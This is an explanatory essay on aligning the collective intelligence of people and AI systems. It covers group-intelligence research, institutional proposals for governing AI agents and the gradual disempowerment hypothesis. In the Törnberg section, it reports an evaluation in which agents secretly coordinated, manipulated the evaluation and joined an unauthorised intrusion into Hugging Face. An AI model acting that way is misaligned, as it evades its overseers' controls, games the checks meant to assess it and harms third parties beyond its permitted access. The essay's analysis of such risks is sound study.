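# Whether the combined intelligence of people and AI systems can be kept aligned with human interests

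## What collective intelligence is and what aligning it would mean

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, reach judgements or produce knowledge as a unit. A surgical team has it when the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses complete an operation that none of them could perform alone. A market has it in a looser sense. Thousands of farmers, millers and bakers each know a little about this year's wheat, and the price at which they trade reflects more of that knowledge than any one of them holds. Science has it on a larger scale and over generations. No physicist has checked every result that modern physics relies on, but together physicists correct errors and build up findings.

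Groups like these increasingly include AI systems, such as language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write, answer questions and carry out tasks. A mixed group is a group, market or society that includes both people and AI systems. Research on AI alignment has mostly dealt with the narrow problem of making a single AI system do what its developers and users intend. People disagree about whether solving that problem would also keep a whole society of humans and AI systems working for human benefit.

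Researchers use the term "collective intelligence" in more than one way. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, distinguish it from the "wisdom of crowds", in which people judge independently and someone averages their answers. Collective intelligence in their stricter sense requires members to interact and adjust to one another. They concede that the literature often doesn't keep the two apart, and the broad definition above covers both. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, define a network's collective cognition as its capacity to pursue, as a unit, the goal for which it was assembled. This definition fits a surgical team well but fits a market or a society less well, because nobody assembled those for a goal, which is much of the reason they are difficult to align.

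### Measuring a group's ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor called general intelligence, or *g*. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports a test of whether groups show the same pattern. The researchers studied 699 people in 192 groups. In their first experiment, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, collective moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources, and then played checkers against a computer.

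Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for many correlated scores, gave one factor that explained 43% of the variation, while the next explained 18%. In a second experiment, with 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%. Woolley and colleagues called this factor *c*. In the first experiment, *c* predicted how well the groups played checkers (a correlation of 0.52), but the average intelligence of their members did not. The second experiment ended with an architectural design problem. Intelligence predicted the results of 63 people who worked on it alone, but members' average intelligence was not a significant predictor of how well groups did.

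Groups had a higher *c* when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and a lower *c* when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, in the groups that wore sensors to record speech). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed data from six studies and found that the factor accounted for only a limited share of group performance. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied to that paper. A larger defence, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor. The best predictor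 was how the group worked together, followed by individual skill and the make-up of the group. Two of the original authors worked on that study, however, and *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the successful replications have come from Woolley's circle, while independent teams report mixed results. It reports that no dominant factor appeared in groups that communicated only by text, and that elsewhere one appeared only for tasks with a clear route to a single correct answer.

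Some of the failed replications are weaker evidence against the original findings than they seem. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between group scores and social perceptiveness, but its correlation of 0.27 was practically the same as the 0.26 reported in 2010. Its sample of 29 groups was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. The finding on turn-taking had less support, since the correlation was close to zero and in the opposite direction.

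The results also depend a good deal on which tasks go into the battery. Blanchard and colleagues tested 105 pairs on reasoning problems and found a correlation of 0.65 between the members' individual intelligence and the pair's collective intelligence, whereas Woolley and colleagues had found 0.15. But Blanchard and colleagues measured both with closely related tests, and a pair solving abstract puzzles needs less tact than a group of five negotiating a shopping trip. Sensitivity to others' emotions still helped the pairs. The defenders have meanwhile refined their view. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed 22 studies and favours a hierarchy with three factors, collective memory, attention and reasoning. It seems safe to say that groups differ in ability and that the way members work together explains part of the difference. Whether one number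 can capture that ability across all tasks remains open.

### When groups judge well

The theory is better established for judgements of fact. A group tends to judge well when its members are competent (right more often than chance), diverse (wrong in different ways) and independent (one member's error does not make another's more likely), and when it has a way to pool their judgements, such as a vote or an average.

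The oldest result comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who in 1785 considered a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If all members have the same chance of being right, better than one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and that likelihood approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, and in a group of 101, about 98%.

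Independence is hard to achieve even among people who never speak to each other, because they may have heard the same witness or learned the same method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) examines this problem at length. Correlated errors are mistakes that members share, so pooling their judgements does not cancel them. Suppose jurors are right 70% of the time in four trials out of five, but only 40% of the time in the fifth, where a convincing witness lies. The average juror is right in 64% of trials. A huge jury will be right in nearly all the trials without the lying witness and wrong in nearly all the others, so its accuracy levels off at 80% however many jurors the court adds.

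For numerical estimates there is an exact relation, which the political scientist Scott Page named the diversity prediction theorem:

*squared error of the group's average = average squared individual error − variance of the guesses*

The variance, which is the average squared difference between the guesses and their mean, measures how diverse the guesses are. The proof splits each person's error into the difference between the guess and the group's mean and the difference between that mean and the truth, then squares the sum and averages over the group. The cross terms drop out because the differences between the guesses and their mean sum to zero.

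Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 95 and 115. Then suppose all three consult the same AI model and adopt its answer, 110.

| | Guesses | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgements | 90, 95, 115 | 116.7 | 116.7 | 0 |
| One shared model | 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The individuals have improved on average, but the group has got worse. Anyone who checked the users one at a time would report a modest benefit from the model, even though only the person who guessed 115 gains. The one who guessed 90 is exactly as far off as before, and the one who guessed 95 is further off.

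This example favors the separate guessers because their errors cancel exactly. If all three had erred in the same direction and guessed 105, 110 and 130, the squared error of their average would have been 225, and the shared answer of 110 would have cut it to 100. So a shared source can help a group whose members already share a bias. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) cautions that more diverse guesses give a better average only if the average individual error stays the same, and greater diversity often raises that error. In the original example, changing the guess of 90 to 40 raises the variance from 117 to about 1,006 and the group's squared error from 0 to 278.

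With that proviso, Page (2007) can fairly claim in *Making the Difference* that diversity matters as much as accuracy in collective prediction. Page's more famous claim, that diversity "trumps" ability, comes from a separate theorem about teams searching for solutions to hard problems. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes that theorem's mathematics and argues that ability is indispensable, but the relation for averages does not depend on that theorem.

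Groups also need a way to sustain diversity, because copying a successful neighbour usually makes sense for the individual. In *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, Hong, Page and Riolo (2012) simulated forecasters who predicted whether an outcome would be good or bad from a few of its attributes, with a small penalty for each attribute they watched. Letting forecasters copy more successful ones lowered the accuracy of the majority, while rewarding them more for being right when others were wrong raised it. The combination of learning alone and earning these market-like rewards produced the most accurate majorities and the least accurate individuals. Real forecasters have other motives, but the simulation shows how a group's accuracy can depend on rules that look wasteful to each member.

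### How AI systems enter groups

An AI system can play several roles in a group, and these affect the group's judgement in different ways. Cui and Yasseri expect its role to range from an assistive tool to a participating member. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) list broader roles that AI systems already play: recommending what people read, moderating what they post and allocating resources among them.

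An AI system used as a tool works for one person, like the model that gave 110 in the example. It may make that person more competent, but once everybody uses it, it becomes a common cause of error. This worry has some support. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) draws on earlier work to contrast people's errors, which often scatter, with language models' answers, which tend to be more alike.

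As a member, the system contributes its own judgements or actions. Adding members does little if they are duplicates. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three copies of one model were no more accurate after deliberating than the average of their separate estimates. A new member can also change how the others behave. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although both do better if both cooperate. Bots were better than people at getting their human partners to cooperate, but the same bots lost this advantage when the partners learned that they were playing a bot.

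An AI system can also carry information between members. Even if it offers no opinions of its own, a program that ranks a news feed, translates a negotiation or summarises a long meeting affects who hears what from whom, and so how independent people's judgements are.

AI can also manage the group by assigning work or deciding how to combine members' contributions. Cui and Yasseri mention algorithms that match volunteers to tasks and assemble efficient groups. Hemmatian and colleagues cite an AI "social planner" that raised cooperation by changing who was connected to whom. In this role, the software controls how the group pools its knowledge, and a poor pooling rule can waste the knowledge of excellent members.

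In practice the roles overlap. An office assistant program may draft one colleague's memo, summarise it for the others and then schedule the meeting where they decide. Confusion about roles also causes problems. Hemmatian and colleagues give the example of blind spots in diagnosis, which arise when a clinical team is wrong about whether a person or a machine is responsible for a given judgement.

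### From ability to alignment

Everything so far concerns what a group can do. No measure of ability can show whom the group's results serve, because a high score on *c* would make a gang more effective too.

A market can become more collectively intelligent and still produce an outcome that none of its members wants, even when nobody in it means harm. In a fishing port with no limit on catches, for example, the skippers want a steady living, the merchants want fresh fish to sell, and high prices draw boats to wherever the shoals are richest. Each year the port gets better at finding and landing fish, which by any reasonable test is a rise in its collective intelligence. Eventually there are no fish left. Every skipper would have preferred a fishery that lasted, but none could save it by staying ashore, because the other boats would have taken the fish.

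If every skipper had an AI system that honestly and competently did what it was asked, which is to find more fish, the fish would run out sooner. Each system would have individual alignment, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend. The port would lack collective alignment, which requires the results of the whole group to serve the people affected by them, whatever each member does alone. Hemmatian and colleagues mention a real counterpart in finance, where trading algorithms whose behaviour is correlated can make markets more volatile. Each algorithm may be following its owner's instructions exactly.

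A group can also serve people's interests when its members don't intend to. Bakers who care only about profit can keep a town supplied with bread, and scientists who mainly want to embarrass their rivals can still catch each other's mistakes. Competition and peer review direct these motives toward useful results, much as a catch limit would have led self-interested skippers to preserve the fishery. So individual alignment is not sufficient for collective alignment and, strictly, not always necessary for it. How much it helps in practice is an empirical question, though AI systems that lied to their skippers would probably not make a port easier to govern.

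### Three readings of human interests

Collective alignment means that results serve human interests, which are, broadly, what people want or would benefit from. Views differ on what this involves. On a preference view, results are good to the extent that people get what they want. On a welfare view, results are good when people's lives go well (they are healthy, secure and in good company), whether or not they asked for the things that make them so. On a third view, what matters is that people keep a say over the future, including the power to reverse decisions they come to regret.

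The same outcome can satisfy one reading of human interests and fail another. Suppose a town dissolves its council and gives an AI system control of its budget and planning, with no way to take that control back. The system accurately predicts what residents want and acts on it. Surveys find nearly everyone content, and people live longer than before. The arrangement succeeds on preferences and welfare, but it fails on continuing say because the residents could not change it, even if they never want to. A video feed can give people exactly the clips they choose every evening while they sleep badly and lose touch with their friends. This satisfies their preferences, or at least those they act on, but harms their welfare. Voters who freely reject a useful vaccine keep their say, at some expense to their health.

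Democratic theory has a related division between correctness and participation. Jury theorems assess a decision by whether it is correct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and set aside people's right to take part in making it. Someone who cares about participation has a complaint against the town's AI system from the first day, even if it decides well enough to satisfy someone who cares only about correctness.

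The choice of reading also affects what would count as evidence of failure. Surveys can reveal frustrated preferences, but they are a poor guide where an AI system has helped to form the preferences it then satisfies, because the gap between wishes and results can close when the wishes change. Measuring welfare requires records of health, income and security. The only way to test whether people still have a say is to find out whether they could change course if they tried. None of the readings settles who counts (the port's residents, villages along the coast, people not yet born) or how to combine conflicting claims, which is a problem in social choice theory.

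These uncertainties affect the whole debate about mixed societies, which has three competing positions. Some think people can keep such societies aligned through well-designed institutions. Institutions are lasting sets of rules and roles, such as courts, markets and elections, that turn individual actions into collective results. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis reply that institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work, money and consent, and that as AI replaces people, society will drift away from human interests without anyone choosing it. Others think that if each AI system reliably does what its developers and users intend, ordinary politics can handle the remaining problems.

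## The view that mixed human–AI societies can be kept aligned through institutions

People who think institutions can keep mixed human–AI societies aligned expect intelligence to grow in networks of people and machines, and they think the rules of those networks will matter more than the character of any one model. Their reasoning is similar to that behind a catch limit, which can save an overfished port without making any skipper less greedy. Parts of this view are much older than language models.

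### The global brain

In the 1930s the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a world encyclopedia that contributors would keep up to date, and called it a World Brain. Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982, and since the 1990s the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has tried to develop the idea into a theory. Heylighen's historical review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, describes the global brain as the network that people form with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links, which solves problems and makes decisions without any person, organisation or machine controlling it. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on rich, continuous contact with the outside world. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could arise only in such a network, not in a sealed computer that kept improving itself.

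Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies the argument to language models. More computing power greatly improves performance on closed problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems. But most decisions concern people, markets, ecosystems or the weather, where a lack of reliable information limits performance more than reasoning ability does. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't predict which person will commit which crime on which day, because nobody has data on what people feel from moment to moment. Language models improved so much because they absorbed knowledge that billions of people had gathered over thousands of years, and they have now absorbed most of it. A system that rewrites its own code may run faster, but it doesn't learn anything new about the world. Heylighen therefore expects intelligence to grow mainly through people and AI systems exchanging data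 and suggestions and making up for each other's limits.

Heylighen also doesn't worry much about the goals of the machines in this network. Living things value survival because natural selection eliminated those that didn't. A language model gets its goals from its users, and it picks up human values along with everything else in its training text. Elsewhere he calls the global brain scenario "fundamentally optimistic", although he admits there are many dangers on the way to it.

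This is a good argument against the idea that a single machine could become omniscient just by thinking. It is a weaker argument that people will remain necessary, because the machine needs contact with the world, and people aren't the only way to get it. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, cites AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that already test hypotheses in experimental biology and operate scientific instruments. Heylighen anticipates this objection, noting that agents still do worse than people at open-ended research, but such findings quickly become outdated.

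### From social intelligence to institutions

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier jumps in intelligence were social rather than improvements in individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored social intelligence outside anybody's head. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system that was, in effect, more intelligent than he was, since he did not understand what the accounts did for the economy.

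They think something similar now happens inside reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The evidence comes from an experiment that two of the three worked on. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and similar subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families. Another language model counted passages in the results that resemble conversation, such as a question followed by its answer, a change of viewpoint or a clash between two views. After correcting for length, the researchers found question-and-answer passages 34.5 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in its ordinary counterpart's, and changes of viewpoint 21.3 points more often.

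The resemblance to conversation might be only a matter of style, so the researchers also tested whether it affects performance. In a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then changed the strength of that pattern while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they amplified the pattern and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed it.

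They then trained a small model on the same game and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and clashes of view became more common even without a reward for them. Models that first studied written dialogues learned faster than models that first studied monologues about the same problems. One model reached 38% after 40 training steps with dialogues and 28% with monologues, and another reached 40% and 18% after 150 steps.

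Evans and colleagues conclude that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems, but the experiment does not support so strong a claim. The doubling in accuracy was found in one fairly small model playing one arithmetic game. Amplifying a random conversational pattern helped by only about four points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain seems to come from amplifying surprise in particular. For the large models, the link with accuracy rests on statistical modelling, not an intervention. A person who says "wait, that can't be right" while adding figures is checking her own work, which may or may not count as a society. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the models simulate a group or a single mind that simulates one. They do show, at least in small models, that reasoning improves when it includes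 challenge and correction.

Evans and colleagues then argue that if intelligence has always grown by becoming more social, its next growth should come from richer societies, which will include both people and AI systems. One person may direct many agents, one AI system may serve many people, and an agent with a hard problem may copy itself, divide the subtasks among its copies and combine the results. They imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually with trillions. They also point out that AI designers have made little use of a century of research on team size, hierarchy and conflict, and would like them to use it.

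Evans and colleagues argue that the main current alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is inadequate for a mixed human–AI society. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child and call it "fundamentally dyadic and unable to scale to billions of agents".

This overstates the problem, because a developer who corrects one model corrects every copy of it, and in that respect the method scales well. But it doesn't address what happens between agents, such as the race for fish among the skippers' obedient AI systems. The argument for institutions needs only this narrower point.

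Their alternative is institutional alignment, which means governing agents through roles, norms and procedures. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Likewise, an agent's identity would matter less than whether it performs its role properly. The roles should also check one another. A labour department's AI system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and the courts' system might examine whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they suggest, financial regulators will be relying on business graduates with spreadsheets to detect trading systems that collude in ways no person could follow. They invoke the founders of the United States for the principle that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself.

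However, an auditor built on the same model as the system it audits may share its blind spots, so giving the two separate institutional roles doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The essay is short and doesn't settle such design details.

### Rules for shared resources and for AI researchers

Much of the relevant theory comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation water. *Governing the Commons* (1990) showed that communities can sustain cooperation through rules about who belongs, who monitors whom, what happens to people who cheat and how to settle disputes. Ostrom later distinguished three levels of rules. In a fishing port, an operational rule would set how much each boat may land this week. A collective-choice rule would determine how the port sets that limit, perhaps by a yearly vote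 of boat owners. A constitutional rule would determine who may change the voting system, and whether fish merchants or coastal villages have a say in it.

Törnberg wants to extend this work to populations of AI agents, and first distinguishes collective capability from collective alignment, a difference that a group's success can obscure. Collective capability is what a population of agents can accomplish, and collective alignment is whether it keeps to the goals and limits people have set. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents took part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, supposedly in isolation. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. Their collective capability rose, but they also organised efforts to manipulate the evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face,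 a company that hosts AI models. Heylighen may well be right that language models have no drive to survive or dominate, but these agents evidently didn't need one to pursue goals nobody had assigned.

A group can meet Törnberg's definition of collective alignment without serving everyone it affects, since people can set bad goals. He acknowledges this, writing that an experiment can test whether agents stick to an objective but can't determine whether the objective is legitimate.

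He proposes seven principles and illustrates them with machine science, in which AI agents do research, write it up and review it. Human science has relied on papers taking months of work, which limits how many reviewers have to read. Agents remove that limit. They also share errors when they run on the same model, and have no professional duty to review anyone else's work. The table gives one rule for each principle and a difficulty it raises. An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent.

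| Principle | A rule for research by AI agents | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision of collective goods | Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers | Operators may collude or produce superficial reviews |
| Accountable and contestable authority | Editors hold power only while they perform well, and independent appeals can overturn their decisions | Editors may play safe, and established ones may accumulate power |
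| Functional differentiation | A journal accepts every sound finding and uses importance only to rank them | Separate judgements may be harder to coordinate |
| Epistemic pluralism and independence | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and record their verdicts before they see each other's | Reviewers who work apart can't pass on useful information |
| Institutionalised criticism and correction | Replications earn rewards, and corrections link to later work that depends on the disputed finding | Agents may raise challenges for tactical reasons |
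| Human direction and delegated autonomy | People set research goals and reward independently confirmed progress, while agents choose the methods | Agents may chase measurable progress and neglect unexpected discoveries |
| Institutional learning and adaptation | Researchers run matched groups of agents under different rules, then revise the rules | Rules that work alone may interfere with each other |

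Ostrom's work supports the principles of reciprocity, contestable authority, human direction and adaptation. Functional differentiation comes from organisational theory. The principles of independence and criticism come mainly from philosophers of science. In some of their models, a community settles on a wrong answer too early because its members communicate too much. The principle of independence also fixes the weakness in Evans and colleagues' mutual audits, as long as someone records which model each auditor runs on.

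Törnberg treats the principles as propositions for testing, because nobody can assume that agents will respond to rules as people do. An advantage of the proposal is that researchers can run controlled tests of it. They can give the same agents the same tasks under two sets of publishing rules, whereas they can't run the same country twice under two constitutions. Törnberg has built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, that puts five of the principles into practice, with machine-readable rules and a public log of every decision. The journal shows that it is possible to write such rules down. Experiments are needed to find out how well rules of this kind restrain agents, and there are now several.

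### Whether people remain members

Even if intelligence is social, the society need not include people. The debate that Kim and colleagues found takes place inside a single model, without human participants. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how superintelligence might arise from many AI agents, each about as capable as a person, coordinating in structures that resemble human organisations. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose studying societies of agents as a subject in their own right. They set four requirements for such a society: each agent pursues its own or its user's objectives, all agents live under shared rules, they make their own decisions, and large numbers of them interact over time. None of these requirements mentions human members, and Lee, Bu and colleagues think no existing system meets all four.

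One reply is that people supply the variety that groups of machines lack. *From AGI to ASI* treats it as an open question how much copies of one model can gain from working together, since human organisations benefit from having different specialists. If copies gain little, people would be valuable members of a mixed group. But developers can also build more varied models, so people's place in the group would depend on a technical problem that many researchers would like to solve.

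Evans and colleagues write, "Crucially, humans remain in the loop," but they also expect most of the minds in the coming society to be non-biological. They do not derive the first claim from the rest of their argument. The principle that power must check power doesn't imply it either, because several rival AI systems could check one another thoroughly while people only watched. Their example of the Sumerian scribe is also ambiguous. The grain accounting system was more intelligent than he was, but that doesn't show whether it served him or the people who grew the grain.

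Törnberg closes this gap by adding the premise that people must keep authority over purposes and acceptable risks, and that this authority must be accountable to those it affects. Agents may then decide how to pursue the goals without asking permission at every step. Because this is a claim about what the rules ought to be, it would hold even if groups of machines turned out to think better without human members. The premise therefore strengthens the position and makes the history of intelligence largely irrelevant to it.

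Louis Rosenberg, founder of the company Unanimous AI, wants to build a superintelligence out of people so that they cannot be excluded from it. In a 2023 article for VentureBeat, he proposed connecting large groups of people so that "human values, morals and interests are inherent at every level". Conversation works best among four to seven people, so his system splits a large group into small ones and places a language model in each. Each model identifies the main points of its group's discussion and passes them to models in other groups, which add them to the conversation there. Ideas can then spread through hundreds of people while each person talks to only a handful.

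*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) compared individuals with groups of about 35 people, connected by AI models that carried messages between them, on a standard test of visual reasoning. Individuals working alone got 45.7% of the questions right on average, and the connected groups got 80.5%, which the researchers translate into an IQ of 128. Much of the gain needs no special technology, because a simulation that pooled the answers of people who had worked alone scored 64.1%. The study had no groups that talked without the AI models, so it can't show how much of the remaining gain came from the AI-carried messages rather than ordinary discussion. Most of the researchers work for the company that sells the system.

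The claim about values assumes more than the claim about accuracy. In the experiment, the AI models added no content of their own, so the group's conclusions came from people. But the software chose which points to pass on and to whom, and it judged how strongly people held their views when it picked the final answer. Bias or carelessness in those choices could change the result even if the software never offered an opinion. The arrangement also depends on the people inside the system to represent those outside it. A thousand employees could deliberate very well about how to sell a harmful product, just as the port was overfished despite having human values at every level.

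Rosenberg's own proposal has moved away from the pure case, in which all the content comes from people. In *Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg (2025) describes deliberation among "Humans and AI Agents", and Unanimous AI (2026) now describes a "hybrid superintelligence" in which people work with AI agents while human values "remain central". Once the agents contribute their own views, the content no longer comes only from people, so its origin can't guarantee that human values stay central. That requires rules about who decides, which is again the problem Törnberg addresses.

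### Reputation, identity and fear of loss

A scientist who fakes data can lose her job, her reputation and the trust of colleagues she will work with for decades. Human institutions rely on the threat of such losses far more than their written rules suggest. AI agents lack most of what makes these threats work. As Törnberg points out, an operator can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new name. Its reputation then has no stable identity to attach to, and an agent that receives a favour may not be around to return it. Heylighen is relaxed about rogue machines because he thinks language models have no drive to preserve themselves. If he is right, they also have nothing to fear from dismissal or deletion, and institutions lose their usual means of discipline.

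Evans and colleagues argue that the role matters more than whoever fills it. This is true of courtrooms only up to a point. Judges and attorneys keep to their roles partly because judges can be removed from office and attorneys can lose the right to practise. Without some such pressure, a role sets out what its holder should do but does not enforce it.

One could try to give agents something to lose, such as a permanent identity with a record, a budget and a chance to grow if they behave. But Heylighen warns that agents able to reproduce with variation would come under natural selection, like viruses, and could evolve values that lead them to compete with people for electricity. A reward scheme that let successful agents multiply would come close to creating these conditions. Supporters of the institutional view differ on this point, because Evans and colleagues welcome agents that split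 into copies. Temporary copies that merge once a task is finished may be harmless, but institutions would have to distinguish them from the persistent, competing copies that Heylighen fears.

Törnberg proposes making named people and organisations responsible for AI agents. Every agent would have an identifiable operator and a record of what it did and which model it ran on. Operators can be fined, sued or barred, and they do fear losses, so older methods of control based on reputation can work on them. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, for instance, it was publicly known which company had been running the agents.

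This seems to me the most practical part of the whole proposal,

 though it covers less than it first appears to. It does nothing about an agent whose operator stays hidden, or about one operator who poses as twenty. It also works best when agents do roughly what their operators planned. Lee and colleagues observe that trading programs with fixed strategies form a society of the firms that run them, because whatever patterns emerge follow from human design choices. The more agents decide for themselves, the less an operator can foresee, and the more a penalty resembles a fine for bad luck. Strict liability, which makes people pay for harm whether or not they were careless, might still push operators to keep their agents under control.

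Every version of this view also relies on someone being able to penalize an operator. That is easy to imagine when the operator is a small laboratory with a few hundred agents, but harder when it is a company whose systems the courts, the regulator and the tax office have all come to depend on.

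## The view that society drifts from human interests when it no longer needs people

People have had influence over institutions because firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, AI will weaken this influence by reducing the need for people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the term. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over society even if no AI system ever rebels and no laboratory makes a sudden breakthrough. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

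### Why a stranger can buy coffee

Anyone in a rich city can buy a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas make this possible, mostly for their own reasons and without thinking about the person who drinks it. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to argue that the system serves the drinker because the drinker has money, which comes mainly from doing work that other people will pay for.

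People can also steer the coffee trade on purpose. A drinker who dislikes how a chain treats its farmers can boycott it, its baristas can strike, and voters can demand regulation. These are forms of explicit control. Implicit alignment is a system's tendency to serve human interests because it needs people's work, money or consent. For example, a café may open at seven because commuters want coffee then, though none of them has tried to influence its hours. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit alignment matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

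The paper gives two figures for the United States. About 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The two overlap because one measures income and the other spending. The labour figure supports the paper's argument better. If AI took over most work, labour's share would collapse, but consumer spending could stay near 70% if the owners of AI companies spent lavishly or the government paid everyone an income. The 70% figure shows that the economy caters to people who have money, but not that most people would continue to have it.

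Labour's share of income survived tractors, assembly lines and computers, which is also a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into more complex work. Someone using a calculator still has to know what to calculate, but AI may be able to do that part too. They also present a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. If the model is right, a decade of rising wages would not refute the hypothesis, so it is difficult to test early.

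### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument in six claims, of different kinds.

| | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will | Historical |
| 2 | Explicit control and implicit alignment keep them that way | Conceptual, with a historical claim about how much implicit alignment contributes |
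| 3 | If these systems rely less on human labour and thought, both weaken, and results may drift from what people want | Prediction |
| 4 | Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively | Prediction |
| 5 | The systems affect each other, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the rest | Historical, extended to the future |
| 6 | If misalignment keeps growing, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe | Prediction, then a conceptual judgement |

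An existential catastrophe, in this literature, is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved.

Claim 1 is modest. Kulveit and colleagues point out that markets have always supported trades that people now find repugnant, and that human trafficking still thrives on human demand. The argument depends mostly on claim 3, which is conditional. None of the six claims states that AI will replace people. That premise comes from a separate argument about competition. It also assumes, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects, that AI progress will continue without interruption.

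### What ties the economy, culture and the state to people

Work and spending tie the economy to human interests. AI could replace workers and make many of the decisions that managers and shoppers now make, such as whom to hire, where to invest and what to buy. A firm that insists on having a person check every decision will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and may go bankrupt. Current rules also favour machines, because employers owe a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions only to human workers. If students and employers expect AI to take over a job soon, students won't spend years training for it and employers won't pay to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to use AI.

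It may be hard to get people to resist this drift. Richard Ngo's essay *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) observes that the short-term gains from efficiency are easy to see and count, while economic thinking has trouble capturing the value of autonomy, which is roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others turn hostile. For example, a town that gives up its farms for cheap imports notices the lower prices in the first week, but learns what the farms were worth only if the supplier becomes an enemy.

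Culture, which Kulveit and colleagues take to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art, has depended on people to carry it. They compare ideas to organisms that compete to spread. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes often spread because they help the communities that adopt them. A sufficiently destructive ideology tends to disappear along with its followers. This limit is very loose, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and ideologies have killed millions of people before reaching it. But if AI systems can write, recommend and respond to cultural material, an idea might no longer need human followers to survive, in which case even this limit would disappear. AI could also produce and test new variants of ideas faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones.

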